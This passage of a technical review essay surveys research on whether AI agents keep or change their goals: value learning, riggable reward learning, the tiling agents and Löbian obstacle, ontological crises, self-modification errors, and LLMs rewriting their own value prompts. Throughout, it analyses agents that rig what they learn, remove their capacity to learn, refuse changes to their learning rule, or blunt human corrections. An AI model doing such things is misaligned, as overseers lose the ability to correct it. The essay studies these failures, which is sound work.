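Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops exploring when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen well short of certainty. He seems to be right. If no evidence could change the paperclip agent's probability of 0.7, it would gain nothing by staying open, and it would lock in A for an expected value of 0.63. Locking in B would have an expected value of only 0.275 (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.80).

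Whether this is a disaster depends on how good the agent's prior and learning rule are. If they lead it to the correct function, people have little reason to want it to keep deferring. But if its designers wanted candles and its prior gives candles no probability, the agent can only treat their rush to switch it off as evidence about clips and cakes, because the table has no column in which both are wrong. Russell expects that designers can avoid leaving out anything important. Yudkowsky expects that any rule people now know how to state would end up far from human values. Neither offered a way to measure that distance, and the post's author declined to judge between them.

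*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues that an agent must represent uncertainty to defer to people, but it adds a corrigible design in which shutdown commands take strict priority over every other task. This design would not rely on uncertainty that the agent may resolve.

### How an agent can steer what it learns

In the cases so far, the agent could not control the evidence. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines agents that pursue a reward function while still learning which one it is, and so can influence what they learn. In the paper's example, a child can ask either parent which career to pursue, and will adopt the first recommendation it gets. The child can get a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function, R_B, but only 1 under the doctor's, R_D. Whether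 asking counts as learning depends on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | Type of process | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | None |
| Each is equally likely to name either career, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | Decides the career whenever they disagree |
| The mother says banker, the father says doctor | Riggable | Always decides the career |

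A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function R depends only on which environment the agent is in, so that the agent's history h is only evidence about which environment that is. Formally, P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), where μ is a possible environment. A process is *unriggable* if no policy can change the average reward function the agent expects to end up with, and *riggable* otherwise. An earlier post, *Proper value learning through indifference*, described the aim as applying "conservation of expected evidence" to an agent's values, so that the agent can't benefit from trying to manipulate them.

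In the second row, the child can't make banking more likely by choosing one parent over the other, but its choice still matters. In a world where the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child becomes certain that banking is correct if it asks the mother and that medicine is correct if it asks the father, though no fact about that world could make both conclusions right.

Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show that learning a reward function can go badly wrong even when the process is unriggable. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its reward function normally favours the side it plays. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Either way, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose to swap,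 because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

Their main result is that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable and that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that gives the same expected reward function after every complete history. An agent would therefore have the same best policies under either process.

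The equivalence guarantees only that the child behaves *as if* it were discovering some fact, which need not be a fact that its parents or anyone else cared about. For the child in the second row, an uninfluenceable version must assign a reward function to each of the four combinations of answers. It can assign an equal mixture of R_B and R_D wherever the parents disagree, but it then has to assign 1.5·R_B − 0.5·R_D where both say banker, and 1.5·R_D − 0.5·R_B where both say doctor. A child who asks its mother and hears "banker" averages the mixture with 1.5·R_B − 0.5·R_D, and gets R_B as before. The arithmetic works, but nobody supposed that 1.5·R_B − 0.5·R_D might be the child's true reward function.

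Riggable processes are worse. Suppose asking the mother in the third row lowers the reward by 1 under either function. Asking her is then the worse choice according to both functions, but the child still does it because it ends up with a reward of 9 as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the agent to sacrifice reward in this way.

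They also trained agents in a grid world version, where each step reduced the reward by 0.1 and an agent that had asked neither parent gave equal weight to the banker's and doctor's reward functions. When both parents would have said doctor, the agent learned never to ask. It took the banker's money and calculated its reward as 4.9, which is half of the 10 for the money minus 0.1 for a step, although the doctor's reward function gave it −0.1.

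Their remedy is to make the correct function depend on what would have happened if the agent had followed some fixed policy. They compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward function that people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent could still write its own message, but it would learn nothing from that about what the people would have written. In the experiment, the fixed policy was to walk straight to the mother, and an agent built this way went directly for the doctor's stethoscope, earning 0.9. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to avoid rigging must settle a great deal in advance.

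### Why an agent might prefer to stop learning

A value learner has reason to accept new evidence about what to value because it judges the future by what it will believe then. A cruder design gives the agent one reward function at a time and replaces it as new data arrives. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes such a system, which currently gives high ratings to a world full of mechanical figures imitating happy people. The system foresees that more training data would lower those ratings and lead it to build fewer figures. If it simply takes the action it now rates highest, and it can remove the part of itself that learns, it may well do so.

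The paperclip agent's choice depends heavily on its design. Suppose that the data have a 0.7 chance of confirming A and a 0.3 chance of supporting B, and that learning uses no resources.

- If the agent has A and the data would overwrite it, it scores learning by A at 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.645, and stopping at 0.90.
- If the agent is a value learner, it scores learning at 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.80, or 0.87, and stopping with A at 0.63.

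Both agents expect the same data and the same workshops. An observation in favour of B changes what the first agent wants, whereas it changes the second agent's opinion about how to get what it already wanted. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update correctly. As Neth notes, the proof assumes that learning doesn't change the agent's utility function, and the overwritten agent violates that assumption.

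Armstrong said in 2015 that we can picture an agent selecting its values either as one agent adjusting probabilities or as a series of agents, each determining the values of the next. He thought the second picture illustrates the problem better. Soares concluded that designers should make the system give low ratings to actions that remove its ability to learn, but said nobody had a complete proposal for doing this. He doubted that locking the relevant code would hold back a powerful system.

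Even a true value learner may sometimes refuse evidence. Neth points out that decision theories that give extra weight to the worst case can recommend avoiding information that might mislead. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, so a sensible agent should allow that it may update wrongly. This can make it rational to turn down free information.

### Whether the evidence supplies an outside standard

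A value learner treats A as evidence and might reject it, so its decision to keep A can be informative, whereas a decision based on A's own scores could not be. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.7 that A is correct and consults a source that it believes is right nine times in ten, whichever function is correct. If the source favours A, that probability rises to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03), or about 0.95, which gives the agent a reason, by its own standards, to keep A.

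But the nine in ten comes from the agent's learning rule. One agent's rule might count the wishes of the factory owner, who wants clips, as evidence of the correct function, while another's counts the wishes of the customers, who want cakes. After both agents have asked everyone, the first is sure of A and the second is sure of B. They agree about what everyone said, so more interviews won't settle their disagreement. They are in the same position as the original agents with A and B, except that they differ in their priors and learning rules instead of their reward functions.

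Each agent also has the usual reason to protect its rule. If a programmer offered the first agent the customers' rule, it would refuse, because it would expect to end up making 5 clips instead of 90. In his exchange with Russell, Yudkowsky warned that the agent would not let its programmers add a line they had left out of the learning rule.

Learning where the rule came from would not help unless the rule made its origin relevant. Soares observes that people who find out what natural selection "intended" sex for do not conclude that contraception is wrong. There may also be no correct function to find. De Font-Reaulx imagines Kurt, who optimises for holiness. Kurt's estimates of holiness could explain everything he does even if nothing were holy, and de Font-Reaulx's account leaves open whether anything makes such estimates accurate.

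Still, a rule for learning what to value may be easier to get right than a direct statement of what to value. Russell compares this to writing down a method for finding square roots instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky accepts that a rule able to learn all human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, though he doubts that anyone knows such a rule. This difference in difficulty matters to designers, who can judge the result by their own standard, but the agent has only the rule to judge by.

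The agent's judgement about A should also be steadier over time than one based on whichever function is installed. If the learning process is unriggable and the agent gives A a probability of 0.7, its later probabilities must average 0.7 whatever it does, so it can't plan to make itself more or less confident in A. If it changes its mind later, it will be responding to evidence it would have accepted today, unless someone has replaced its learning rule.

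## Whether the agent can carry its reward function into a changed self

An agent that wants to keep its reward function, or its rule for learning one, can still lose it through other changes. It may have to hand control to a successor whose actions it can't foresee. It may learn that the world doesn't contain the things its function refers to. Or it may make mistakes while rewriting itself. The 2016 theorem about realistic agents doesn't rule out these losses, because it assumes that the agent reasons perfectly and that its function scores histories of actions and percepts, which stay the same whatever the agent believes about the world.

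### An agent that acts only on proof

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an agent's trust in its successors in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent *tiles* if it is willing to build a successor of its own kind, which builds another in turn, like identical tiles spreading across a floor. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski describes the problem as a question of when one intelligence can trust another.

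Suppose the paperclip agent's target, G, is for the workshop to make at least 90 clips. The agent reasons in a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic, and takes an action b only when it has proved in T that b leads to G. It is considering whether to build a successor with the same target, formal system and rule for choosing actions, but a much faster computer.

The agent can't work out in advance everything the successor will do. If it could, it wouldn't need a faster successor. It therefore has to argue in general terms:

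1. The successor will do b only if T proves that b leads to G.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore, if the successor does b, the workshop will reach G.

The agent can check line 1 by reading the successor's code, but line 2 is harder. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that when all the agents share the same axioms, trust requires a formal proof that whatever the later agents conclude will be true. A consistent system can't prove this about itself.

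### Why the system cannot vouch for itself

Here □P means "T proves P". For line 2, the agent needs a proof of □P → P for every action b that the successor might take, where P is the claim "if the successor does b, the workshop will reach G". By Löb's theorem (1955), T can prove □P → P only if it can prove P.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. A system like T can express claims about its own proofs, so there is a sentence L that is equivalent in T to "if T proves L, then P". Suppose that T proves □P → P. Then T can also carry out the following argument:

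1. If T proves L, it also proves □L, because it can check its own proofs.
2. L is equivalent to □L → P. So if T proves L, it proves □L → P, and with line 1 it proves P. In symbols, □L → □P.
3. By supposition, □P → P. Together with line 2, this gives □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
5. Since T has proved L, it can prove □L, and P follows by line 3.

The agent can therefore prove that the successor's proofs about b are reliable only if it already has its own proof that b leads to G, which defeats the purpose of building a faster successor. The agent also needs line 2 for every action, including smashing the clip machines. If T proved line 2 in general, it would also prove that smashing the machines leads to 90 clips, and the successor could act on that proof. If P is the claim that 0 = 1, a system that proves that all its own theorems are true also proves that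 0 = 1.

This gives the agent no reason to doubt T, which it may use regularly without finding an error. The two agents also agree about clips. The agent would be just as unable to approve an exact copy of itself. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine avoids part of the problem because it needs a proof only when it rewrites itself. But to replace its proof search with a faster one based on the same axioms, it would seem to need a proof that it could trust the new search.

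### Successors that use weaker systems

Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a system from proving that whatever a weaker system proves is true. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ with the added axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can prove that a successor using T₄ will act only in ways that lead to G. That successor can approve one that uses T₃. After five handovers, the agent in charge uses T₀ and can't approve a successor even as strong as itself.

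Every agent in this chain has the same goal, so the goal survives each handover, but eventually an agent can't make a successor. The designers could start higher up, for instance with a system that combines all the numbered ones. An agent using that system could approve a successor at any numbered level, such as one million, but it would have to pick one, and the countdown would begin there. Mathematicians can extend the levels far beyond the ordinary numbers, but every descending sequence of them is still finite.

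An agent can also trust its successors too easily. Yudkowsky described an agent whose goal is to have a button pressed at any time. If it can prove that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, it doesn't need to press the button now. The successor reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed, although every agent in the chain wanted it to be. A good account of trust has to let an agent hand its goal to a successor without letting the work be put off forever.

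### Probabilities instead of proofs

People don't demand proof that their reasoning is sound before they go to sleep and leave decisions to their future selves. Perhaps an artificial agent should also settle for a high probability that its reasoning is sound.

In 2013, Paul Christiano and others showed that a system can assign probabilities to all the sentences of a language, including sentences about those probabilities, and be almost entirely right about them. If it gives a sentence a probability strictly between a and b, it is certain that the probability lies strictly between a and b. However, it can't always know the exact value. For example, it gives the sentence "this sentence has a probability below 0.5" a probability of exactly 0.5, but can be sure only that the value is within any chosen margin of 0.5, however small. This is much more self-knowledge than Löb's theorem allows a system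 of proofs. The proof shows that such an assignment exists, but doesn't give a way to compute it.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published *logical induction*, an algorithm that computes probabilities for mathematical claims it has not yet proved. It sets these probabilities like prices in a market where simple programs bet on the claims, and none of the programs can exploit the prices for unlimited profit. In the long run, the algorithm's probabilities come to defer to its later ones. Conditional on its later probability for a claim being at least 0.7, its present probability for the claim is about 0.7 or more. This guarantee holds only in the limit, and the algorithm is far too slow to run on anything interesting. The guarantee also covers only beliefs, and an agent might trust its successor's beliefs while doubting what the successor would do with them.

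### What it takes to trust a later decision

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) consider decisions rather than beliefs. An agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self, given the opportunity. They argue that a desirable property rarely tiles, or persists through self-modification, on its own. An agent may keep its reward function only because it also keeps its way of making decisions, so the analysis has to cover both.

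One of their examples shows how an agent could want to change its way of deciding while keeping the same reward function. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10, or $45. After heads, paying just loses $10. An agent that decides by what it knows at the time would then refuse, so before the toss it has a reason to rewrite itself as an agent that pays. It wants dollars both before and after the rewrite, but it expects to get more of them if its later self decides differently.

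Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory* removes this conflict by having the agent do whatever it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Demski and colleagues consider two versions. In the later one, the agent chooses a complete policy at the start, covering every observation it might make. They prove that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification. For any policy in which a robot rewires itself, there is another in which it only pretends to use the soldering iron and then behaves as the rewired robot would have. If outcomes depend only on what agents do, the two policies have equal value.

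This fairness condition excludes the supplier who sold wire only to agents that valued cakes. Demski and colleagues also find the result unsatisfying because one calculation settles everything in advance, so the agent never has to trust a later self that does its own thinking. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had held that any account of trust must allow for a successor whose actions the agent can't predict.

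Dai's earlier version comes closer to this, because it chooses each action separately, based on what the agent expects its other choices to be. But these choices can be poorly coordinated. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If the agent expects its other self to press red, it will press red too, so it would have a reason to modify itself into an agent that planned both presses together. Demski and colleagues prove that this version also has no strict preference for self-modification if it never faces such traps. They then criticise their own proof, because the agent's trust in itself rests only on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good.

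They then replace that assumption with several narrower ones. For instance, each self-modification may change only one of the agent's responses, and may not force further modifications. An unsigned technical note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, points out that the resulting theorem still requires *logical omniscience*, which means knowing every logical consequence of one's beliefs. The note tries to remove this requirement by using logical induction. If the agent's estimate of how well its later choices will go is off by at most ε, and the note's other assumptions hold exactly, no self-modification can look better than the best alternative by more than ε. The note then gives demanding conditions under which such errors average out to zero as the agent learns, including either independence between the agent's choices or a good deal of deliberate exploration.

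Like Hibbard's proposition, all these theorems rule out only a *strict* preference for changing, so they don't cover ties.

Demski has since relaxed one of the less realistic assumptions in the set-up. The earlier paper treated self-modifying actions as a separate class with known and certain effects. In a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, any action might disrupt the agent's own computation (Demski 2026, *Understanding Trust project update*). According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, his more recent work models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and the progress of AI as another, and examines when the first should trust the second. A paperclip agent considering a faster successor must also decide whether to trust it, and so far the theory answers that question only under assumptions that no real agent would meet.

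### When the agent's picture of the world changes

Even if the agent trusts its successor, the successor may come to describe the world in terms that don't appear in function A. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent inside the world it reasons about must use a model small enough to fit within that world. Such a model will leave things out, so a capable agent should expect to replace it, perhaps many times.

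de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls the resulting problem an *ontological crisis*. An ontology here is the agent's model of what exists. He imagines an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as a fact about moving atoms. When it adopts quantum physics, it may find that its new model contains no atoms of the kind its goal refers to. Totschnig took cases like this as evidence that new understanding leads agents to revise their goals. De Blanc's question is more practical. If the agent wants to go on pursuing the goal it had, what should it now do?

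His proposal is to translate. The old utility function assigns numbers to old states. If the agent can work out which old states correspond to each new state, it can score a new state by looking up the scores of its counterparts. The correspondence, φ, may be uncertain, so for each new state it gives a set of probabilities over old states. The new score is the average

U_new(s) = Σ_o φ(o | s) · U_old(o)

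where s is a new state and o runs over the old ones.

The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc considers models with a limited number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes with certain probabilities, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends only on the new state. He wants φ to match the two models as closely as their structure allows, regardless of how the states are named.

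To test a candidate φ, he also needs a map in the other direction, which he writes as φ⁻¹ although it may not be an exact inverse. The agent starts with a new state, translates it into old terms, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translates the prediction back. The result should agree with what the new model predicts directly. Sensor readings should also agree after translation. Write T^x for a model's table of how states change under action x, A for its table of sensor readings, and D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, the mismatch in one direction is

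Σ_x D(T₁^x ‖ φ⁻¹T₀^xφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ)

De Blanc adds the corresponding sum for the other direction, and picks the pair of maps that makes the total as small as possible.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The best translation from ten runs of his program was roughly this:

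| New location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old counterpart | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |

Location 5 therefore scores 1 and the others score 0, so the agent walks to the right end, as most people would expect.

A different goal gives a less obvious answer. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand at the old location 3, which was both third from the left and second from the right. These are now different places. By de Blanc's figures, the second from the right scores 1 and the third from the left about 0.5, so the agent goes to the second from the right. But the two descriptions were equivalent under the old function, so an agent that went to the third from the left would not clearly have abandoned its goal.

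### Two translations that fit equally well

The two ends of the corridor give different sensor readings, so the method can distinguish left from right. The next case follows from de Blanc's definitions, though it isn't in his paper.

Suppose that, under the agent's old theory of matter, a sealed coil of wire is in one of two hidden states, *left* or *right*. The agent can leave the coil alone or flip it to the other state, and its sensors give the same reading either way. The agent's reward function assigns 1 to left and 0 to right. In a better theory that replaces the old one, the coil is either *up* or *down*. Flipping the coil also switches it between these two states, and the sensors still give the same reading for both.

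| Translation | Score of up | Score of down | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up is left, down is right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Up is right, down is left | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Even odds of either | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 ln 2, about 5.5 |

Both definite translations fit perfectly, but they would give the agent's successors opposite goals. Averaging the two makes the agent indifferent to the coil. The average is also a much worse translation by de Blanc's measure, because it loses the effect of a flip.

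The agent can't use its original function to choose between the two goals, because that function gives no score to up or down until the agent has adopted a translation. Trying to preserve its goal doesn't help either, because "the original" no longer refers to a single function, and a successor with either translation could claim to have kept it without being wrong. The same kind of symmetry stopped a neutral judge from ranking clips above cakes, but this agent isn't trying to be neutral and would favour its own function if it could tell which one that was.

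The agent might have a further clue, such as a record that the coil started out left and an estimate in the new theory that it started out up. De Blanc's method doesn't use such clues, though one could presumably extend it to do so. Exact ties should also be rare in large models, which have few perfect symmetries, but near ties could cause similar trouble. Even in the corridor, de Blanc's program, which started from random maps and improved them step by step, got stuck on several different translations, so two copies of one agent could end up with different functions merely because they started the search from different maps. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would be computationally intractable for large models.

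### Ways to avoid the translation

An agent whose reward function refers only to its own percepts never needs to translate that function, because a better theory of the world doesn't change what its sensors reported. De Blanc mentions this option but rejects it because such an agent may learn to manipulate its signal. The chess agent that tampered with its chessboard program had this kind of reward function.

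Hibbard proposed that designers write the reward function as a set of specifications, which the agent matches to structures in whatever model it has learned. When the model changes, the agent can repeat the matching. This works well if the specification describes something that any good model would have to contain, such as an object with a certain shape and weight. It doesn't help with the coil, because no description in terms of flips and sensor readings distinguishes up from down. A specification may also match nothing in the new model, or match several things that the designers would have wanted to keep apart.

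De Blanc suggests that in practice the programmers could specify a family of possible models in advance and have the function translated into each one before switching the agent on. They could then inspect the results and break any ties themselves. The agent would have no crisis as long as the family included a model that was true or close enough. If the agent learned that none of the models was right, the problem would return, and by then the programmers might not be able to intervene.

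A value learner could treat the two translations of the coil function as rival hypotheses about what is correct. If nothing it could observe favored either one, it would stay at even odds forever and be indifferent to the coil. Demski hopes for a better result, and says in his project update that researchers may soon be able to describe concepts such as agency and corrigibility in a formalism that handles changes of ontology from the start. He attributes most of this hope to Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts*.

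### How small mistakes can grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, take the 2016 model of self-modification and make the agent slightly irrational. They consider four kinds of imperfection:

- An *ε-optimiser* may choose an action whose expected total utility is up to ε below the best available.
- A *misaligned* agent has a utility function that is off by up to ε at each step.
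- An *ignorant* agent has probabilities for the next percept that are off by up to ε.
- An *impatient* agent discounts the future more heavily than it should.

Only the ε-optimiser's losses can grow exponentially with time, because it discounts the loss from a future mistake to the moment of choice. The chess agent has a discount factor γ of 0.9 and gets 0.6 units of utility per step from good play. On its first move, it values all its play from move 62 onwards at only 0.9^61 × 6, or a little under 0.01. If ε is 0.01, the agent may therefore install a successor that plays perfectly for the next sixty moves and then never plays again. The loss is within ε when the agent makes this choice, but by move 62 it amounts to all the utility the agent could still have gained.

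Without self-modification, this couldn't happen. The agent would choose its 62nd move when it got there, and the rule that it must come within 0.01 of the best would apply again. With self-modification, the agent can determine what happens in the distant future by a decision it makes early, when that future counts for very little.

In general, a loss of δ at step t is equivalent to a loss of γ^(t−1)·δ at the first step. An ε-optimiser can accept this if it is no more than ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1), up to the maximum possible total of 1/(1 − γ). Tětek and colleagues prove that this bound is close to the worst case. A low probability also reduces the expected loss. If a certain percept has one chance in a thousand of appearing, the agent may install a successor that would lose 9 units of utility after seeing it, because the expected loss is only 0.009.

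The other three kinds of agent are each slightly mistaken about something, but optimise perfectly given that mistake. None of them accepts a modification that it thinks will make things worse, so the mistake stays the same size from one successor to the next. The misaligned agent, for instance, passes on its slightly wrong function unchanged. The resulting loss doesn't grow, but it can still be large. The table gives Tětek and colleagues' upper bounds on the loss, calculated for ε = 0.01.

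| Imperfection | γ = 0.9 (maximum total 10) | γ = 0.99 (maximum total 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect optimising, step 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Imperfect optimising, step 50 | 1.7 | 0.016 |
| Imperfect optimising, step 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Misaligned function, any step | 0.2 | 2 |
| Inaccurate beliefs, any step | 1.7 | 99.5 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, since ε measures a different thing for each kind of agent. Greater patience delays the collapse of the ε-optimiser. The bound reaches its maximum at step 67 when γ is 0.9 and at step 918 when γ is 0.99. But patience also gives wrong beliefs more time to do damage. A patient agent whose forecasts are off by one percentage point could lose nearly everything, or at least half, since the bound may be up to twice the true worst case. The impatient agent's loss is also fixed, and depends on how far its discount factor is from the correct one.

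These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. Their model limits the size of each error but doesn't specify how often errors occur or in which direction. An agent whose errors were random would rarely choose the particular successor that ruins move 62. People also can't correct the agent in this model, though correction would limit the damage.

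Knowing about its own weakness might not protect the agent. It could resolve to be more careful about self-modification, but Tětek and colleagues observe that its reasoning about how careful to be would be subject to the same error. They leave open whether an agent would be reluctant to change itself under a different model, in which it could reason more reliably about its own limits than about the rest of the world.

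The agent also might not see anything to correct. If it cares about the discounted total, it has lost at most 0.01 by that measure, and its judgement on the first move was almost perfect. The collapse matters to someone who cares about move 62 as much as move 1 and used a discount factor only to make the calculation manageable. Tětek and colleagues think this is the likelier reason for using one. If so, the agent no longer does what its designers wanted, even though it has kept the reward function they wrote.

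### Changes that make an agent worse at learning

A change can damage the agent's ability to learn as well as affect its actions, and this damage is easy to miss because performance may improve at the same time. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) calls this conflict the *utility-learning tension*. An agent may rationally make an edit because the edit improves its score on the evidence so far, even though the edit also removes the conditions under which evidence is a reliable guide to new cases.

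A standard result in learning theory shows how. Suppose the paperclip agent is learning to tell good wire from bad, and chooses among K possible rules by testing them on m samples. With 95% confidence, every rule's error rate on the samples is within

√( (ln K + ln 40) / 2m )

of its true error rate. If there are 1,000 rules and 1,000 samples, the gap is at most 0.07, so a rule that does well on the samples will do nearly as well on new wire. Now suppose the agent rewrites itself so that it can use any lookup table with 1,000 yes-or-no entries. There are 2^1000 of these. One of them can record the right answer for every sample, so the agent's measured error falls to zero and the edit looks excellent. But the guaranteed gap has risen to 0.59, which is useless for a yes-or-no question. The agent would need about 66,000 samples to get the old guarantee back.

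The guarantee covers the worst case, whatever the wire is like. Large neural networks often do well on new data even though simple bounds like this one don't guarantee it, so an agent that breaks the bound may still learn well, but it loses this reason to expect that it will. An agent that chooses its edits by measured performance also has no reason to stay where the guarantee holds.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) applies the idea to human correction. The paper explains that the guarantees hold only if a single limit applies to the capacity of all the models the agent could reach by editing itself. Once capacity outgrows the supply of corrections, the agent can treat each correction as a special case. Suppose the owner tells the paperclip agent not to take wire from the neighbour's fence. An agent with a few simple rules would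 have to change one of them, and would probably stop taking other people's wire. The agent with the lookup table can just add an entry about that fence.

Wang and colleagues call an agent *teachable* if it can still take in new human information after any series of permitted self-modifications. Most discussions of incorrigible agents are about motive, as with the agent that guards A because A rewards doing so. Wang and colleagues describe how an agent could become impossible to correct without wanting to. In their simplest example, a learner gets feedback through two channels, one for task success and one for human correction. A series of edits reduces the weight on correction almost to zero. The agent remains good at its task and still processes corrections, but they hardly affect it.

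They also suggest that agents will have an incentive to blunt corrections, since corrections can interfere with reward. For an agent that scores everything by A, this adds little to the goal-preservation argument, because blunting corrections is one more way to protect A. Unintended blunting is more troubling for a value learner, which tries to find out whether A is correct and may lose the ability to do so through edits it made for other reasons, such as saving memory.

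It is unclear how likely this is. Wang and colleagues present their account as a position, supported by a small synthetic study in which visible competence stayed nearly the same while corrections lost their effect. They cite better evidence for one part of the account. Neural networks that train for a long time on changing tasks can lose the capacity to learn new ones, even when they cannot edit themselves. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, reports that among coding agents that rewrite their own code, a high benchmark score is an unreliable sign of how much an agent can go on improving itself. Neither finding concerns an agent's goals, but both show that present performance can be a poor guide to the capacity for later change.

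One remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is a *plasticity reserve*, a part of the system that ordinary optimisation can't use up, so that it remains available for later corrections. A realistic agent with function A would remove the reserve if it could, because the space could be used to make clips, just as the indifferent agent left out its button to gain one clip. A value learner would have its own reason to keep the reserve, at least while it expected to learn something that might change its mind.

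## What language models do when their values are open to change

The theory describes agents that can edit their own goals, and a few researchers have tried something similar with language models. Developers steer these models with a *prompt*, written instructions that a model reads before it acts. The researchers put a statement of values in the prompt and let the model rewrite it, then see which values it keeps.

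### Agents that edit their own value statements

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the theory. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 improves a program over 15 sessions of up to half an hour each. Only the files it saves carry over between sessions. At the start of each session, it reads an instruction file that tells it to make the one change that most advances its values.

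Liang and colleagues wrote four value statements of about 135 words each, based on Schwartz's theory of human values. *Openness* calls for bold rewrites and for treating nothing as finished. *Conservation* calls for taking the smallest well-tested step and stopping once a problem is solved. *Enhancement* calls for beating the current record, and *transcendence* for being useful to everyone the work reaches. As controls, some agents read only that they had no inherent values, and others read a placebo text about birdsong and late-afternoon light.

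In the main experiment, the software restored the original statement before every session. All ten openness runs outscored all ten conservation runs on a programming-contest problem in which the program draws a polygon around as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. The openness agents also used different search methods from the conservation agents. The placebo had no detectable effect on the score.

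In a follow-up on the same problem, the agent could edit its values in every session, and it read the new version in the next one. This is similar to the 2016 model of Everitt and colleagues, in which each action sets the utility function for the next step. The table gives the average final score over ten runs.

| Starting values | Fixed | Editable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 | −14,685 |
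| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 | +25,307 |
| Enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 | −5,945 |
| Transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 | −11,346 |
| Placebo | 549,616 | 542,313 | −7,303 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 | +2,155 |

The six averages spanned 60,383 points when the agent's values were fixed and 20,391 when it could edit them, about a third as much. Only the fall for openness (p = 0.009) and the rise for conservation (p = 0.045) were statistically significant, and the second result is not very strong given six comparisons. Editing didn't help overall, as the mean of the six averages was about 548,000 with fixed values and 546,000 with editable ones.

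Liang and colleagues offer only a preliminary reading of what the agents wrote. They found that most revised statements became highly specific to the task and that statements tended to grow to several times their original length. They don't list what each agent kept or dropped, so we can't tell whether an openness agent deleted its commitment to bold rewrites or kept it and added many notes about polygons.

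These agents may have preserved their goals even though they rewrote the value statement. The instruction file also gave them a task and a scoring program that they were not allowed to change, and they may have treated the value statement as advice about how to score well. Rewriting it would then be like revising a subgoal, which is consistent with the preservation argument. An agent following the openness statement might even have a reason to revise it, since the statement describes transformation as good in itself. Finding out whether an agent treated its values as final would require checking whether it kept them when they lowered its score.

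### Models that write their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, started six models with an empty system prompt (the instructions a model reads before each conversation). In each round, the model drafted a new prompt, tried it out in test conversations, and then either adopted a draft or declared itself finished. In some runs the model had no assigned goal, in some it was asked to make itself happier, and in others it was asked to make itself better. Most of the 54 runs were limited to 20 rounds.

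The two Claude models declared themselves finished in all 18 of their runs, usually after a few rounds. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in only one of nine, and it still didn't stop when Stroganov extended one of its runs to 101 versions. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs of every model, usually from the first version, but the wording was less stable. In 22 of the 54 runs, a later prompt dropped all the words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that an earlier one had contained. One Claude model cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

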